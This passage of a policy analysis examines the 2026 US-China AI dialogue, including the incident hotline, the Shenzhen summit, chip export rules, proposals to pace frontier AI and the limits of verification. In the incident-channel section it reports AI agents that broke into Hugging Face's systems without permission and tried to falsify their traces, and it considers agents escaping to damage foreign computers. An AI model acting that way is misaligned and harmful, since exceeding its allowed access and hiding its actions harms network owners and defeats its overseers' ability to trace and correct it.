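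The two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and has continued to write "artificial intelligence". The difference is trivial, but it suggests the two sides may also disagree about what counts as an incident.

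### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent described his aims for the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep people in command of AI. Before leaving for China, he said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

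Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, the incident channel or any exchange of testing methods.

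Bessent did not describe a session in his reported remarks after the trip either. There is therefore no public evidence that the dialogue promised for November had taken place by the last week of the month, and no known result. Officials may have discussed AI around the summit without announcing it. The New York discussion could easily have gone unannounced too if Xinhua had left out one sentence. The presidents expect to meet again at a summit in Miami in mid-December.

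Bessent did report one new understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Without a text, it is hard to know what the two men agreed to, especially since Bessent spoke at first of any military decision and later of a "major military operation". The first phrase would cover a program's choice of which radar signal to jam, which few officers would call a major operation.

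The understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached on nuclear weapons, but it has less backing. Neither government could tell if the other broke the rule, because it could not see whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or simply pressed a button.

The official steps from 2024 to 2026 come to this:

| Date and place | Step | Kind of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials discuss AI | Talk |
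| May 2026, Beijing | The presidents agree to start a dialogue | Talk |
| 20 September 2026, New York | Trade negotiators discuss AI | Talk |
| 25–26 September 2026, Washington | Both governments announce a regular dialogue | Talk |
| 25–26 September 2026, Washington | Both governments announce an incident channel | Notification, once it works |
| 10 November 2026, New York talks' American lead | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices | Talk, which could lead to joint research |
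| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | The presidents reportedly agree on human control of military decisions | A rule without verification |

An exchange of testing practices would become joint research only if the two countries' scientists ran tests together. They could start with a published model, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did in 2024.

### Chips as a bargaining matter

The American government restricts China's access to advanced chips because it wants to stay ahead. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, which Bessent described as second tier. He said few Chinese orders had come in because China was building its own chips, and he thought it was "probably many years behind" in making them.

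On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, increasing scrutiny of exports to several countries and restricting Chinese companies from remotely renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story in Mint, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and its Chinese partners resented this restriction more than any other that week.

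China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers need these minerals. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

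China also objects to American-led technology alliances. The United States and nine other countries signed an agreement on AI supply chains shortly before the summit. Asked about the agreement on 16 November, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said that countries should not divide AI along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (China News Service, 2026). In September her colleague Guo Jiakun had said that the United Nations should have the main role in governing AI, with the American dialogue alongside it. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Fox News reported that he had also said both he and Xi wanted regulations. The two statements are consistent if he meant that each country should set its own.

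Including chips in the AI talks could help discourage secret development. If Washington made access to chips depend on openness about their use, Beijing would have something to lose by cheating. Neither government has proposed this, and the bargain would become less valuable to China as Chinese chips improved. The remote-access rule also has a drawback for American intelligence. When a Chinese company rents American chips from a data centre in a third country, the operator knows who the customer is and can usually see how many chips it uses. If the company moves the same work to a domestic site with Huawei chips, it leaves far fewer records that Americans can read.

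The trade setting also makes the dialogue easier to lose. Xiao recommended that the governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, but Washington imposed new ones just before the Shenzhen summit. The summit went ahead anyway, so the dialogue may be more durable than Xiao feared, or it may matter too little to either side to be worth suspending.

### Would either country slow down?

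In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI's capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The letter did not specify the tools for pacing, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress.

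Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the speed of their progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company might notice an unusually capable model long before its release, but they would be looking for danger on behalf of the American public. The Chinese government would learn only what the evaluators published, and it has no comparable commitment from Chinese companies to offer in return.

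Bessent had already rejected a halt on 8 September, saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". After Shenzhen he added that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

His argument is a good reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't show that China would refuse to stop if the United States did too. Neither government has publicly asked the other whether it would. Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at a state institute in Beijing, describes the same problem in an article for the Hong Kong site HK01. Li calls the race a prisoner's dilemma in which neither country will pause alone, because each fears losing the initiative in computing, military AI and industrial standards. Li asks whether the two could find a way to control the pace of development together.

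Official Chinese statements do not go that far. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has said that a country should embrace the new opportunities but fit brakes before driving off, which is an argument for safety measures, not for slower development. An October commentary from the state-run site China Economic Net complains that technology barriers hold back both countries' AI industries. On this view, cooperation should make AI advance faster. Beijing may also suspect, reasonably, that a pause would preserve the American lead, since the United States says it wants to stay ahead.

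The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing has a selfish reason to reconsider. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power. It probably thinks it can control its own AI companies, and may worry more that an American company, hurried by competitors and investors, will release something that causes chaos in China.

The American government has been more willing to hold back AI models than Bessent's remark suggests. The think tank reports that the Trump administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The administration's rules for such cases are secret. Delaying a release may well protect the public, but the research continues in the meantime. To an analyst in Beijing, a powerful model that the government keeps off the market under unpublished rules looks very much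 like a withheld result.

Chinese state television raised a related complaint before the September talks. It set two conditions for a discussion with the United States: separating genuine security threats from technological competition, and proving that any rules also bind American companies, with public rules and independent audits. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That seems generous, since the federal rules remain secret and the audits are more than a year away. Audits can also reassure Chinese officials only if the results reach them in a form they can believe.

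### What specialists want from the dialogue

Xiao would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists. Bessent's list of possible topics is similar and includes AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments can discuss these dangers without admitting anything about their own work, so each will probably learn little about what the other is secretly building.

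Some of Xiao's proposals would go further. The two countries could list infrastructure, such as hospitals or power grids, that neither may attack with AI. This rule would be easier to check than one about training runs, because a country would know when someone had attacked its hospitals, though not always who. Xiao also wants a technical working group that meets regularly, and safe places, perhaps in other countries, where scientists can disagree openly without risking their next visa. American and Chinese researchers now have fewer chances to meet. Xiao blames both governments for the lack of progress and says that Beijing has not published a clear agenda, which leaves the Americans to decide most of what the talks cover.

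The Center for American Progress proposed five outcomes for the September meeting: a hotline, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a promise to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. The governments agreed to the hotline and to further talks. They have not announced a shared definition, a working group on pacing, or a promise to publish.

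The proposal to publish control methods is the most directly relevant to secrecy. The think tank argues that better methods give no country a lasting advantage, because a rival that lacks them may build something dangerous to everyone. It wants the United States to publish some of them even if China does not. The argument is persuasive for methods that mainly prevent accidents but less so for dual-use ones, and the think tank itself wants Washington to guard other American technology closely.

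A promise to publish would be hard to enforce, because a government cannot prove that its rival is withholding a paper it has never seen. But if the rival suddenly stopped publishing, the promise would make that harder to explain as commercial secrecy.

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side has much reason to stop competing. He still sees some value in the talks as a way for the governments to understand the risks and build confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for a conversation about how each country sees those risks and what it can do about them at home.

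### What an incident channel could reveal

The governments have not said which incidents they would report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely example is an AI agent that gets into another country's computers without permission. The two governments would first need rules that make their own companies report such incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling each other, and technical staff to do it. On this basis a warning might travel as follows:

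1. A company discovers that its agent has broken into a foreign network, and tells its own government.
2. The government decides whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad.
3. Its technical staff tell their counterparts which systems the agent entered and how to recognise and stop it.
4. The other government searches its own networks and replies.

The Hugging Face attack shows how slow the first step can be. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could hardly have sent an accurate warning for a week.

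A fast channel is useful only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Xiao suggests named contact points in particular agencies, which might help because a technical official can answer a call without making a political decision.

Such a channel is mainly meant to stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and it could be valuable for that alone. It would do much less to expose secret development, because each government decides what to report. A state with a hidden AI project would not report an accident that stayed inside the building. If an agent escaped and damaged computers abroad, the state could stay silent, deny it, or blame a well-known company.

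A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union worked better because each side could check the other's compliance independently. It required each country to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Satellites could detect a launch within minutes, so a missing notice would have been obvious, but they cannot detect an AI agent misbehaving on a private server.

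Still, the channel could help when an accident crosses the border. If an unidentified AI agent shut down a port in Shanghai, Chinese officials could already study the agent's traces, but the channel would also let them ask Washington whose it was. If Washington denied that any American developer was involved and the evidence later pointed to a military laboratory in Virginia, Beijing would have caught it in a specific lie. But a skilled agent might falsify its traces, as the agents at Hugging Face tried to do.

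As an invented example, suppose a secret project has a 10% chance each year of an accident that reaches the rival country, and the rival can trace half of such accidents to their source. The chance that an accident exposes the project would then be 5% a year, or about 14% over three years. If questions asked through the channel let the rival trace three quarters of such accidents, the chance would rise to 7.5% a year, or about 21% over three years. By comparison, in the illustrative figures for a joint laboratory, even the most favourable case required a 25% chance of discovery before the secret lead became usable. Careful projects would also have fewer accidents, so the channel would tend to expose careless projects.

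The channel could mislead a government that relied on it too much. A state might honestly and promptly report many small incidents at its companies, and gain a reputation for openness that helped protect a military project it never mentioned. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, which will push them to say as little as possible in each report.

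Domestic reporting rules, such as the American rule of October, may be more useful than the channel. A government that receives incident reports knows more about its own companies and can answer another country's questions truthfully if it wants to. The channel would make secret work noticeably harder to hide only if a serious incident also gave the other country the right to request records or send specialists to the site, which neither government has proposed.
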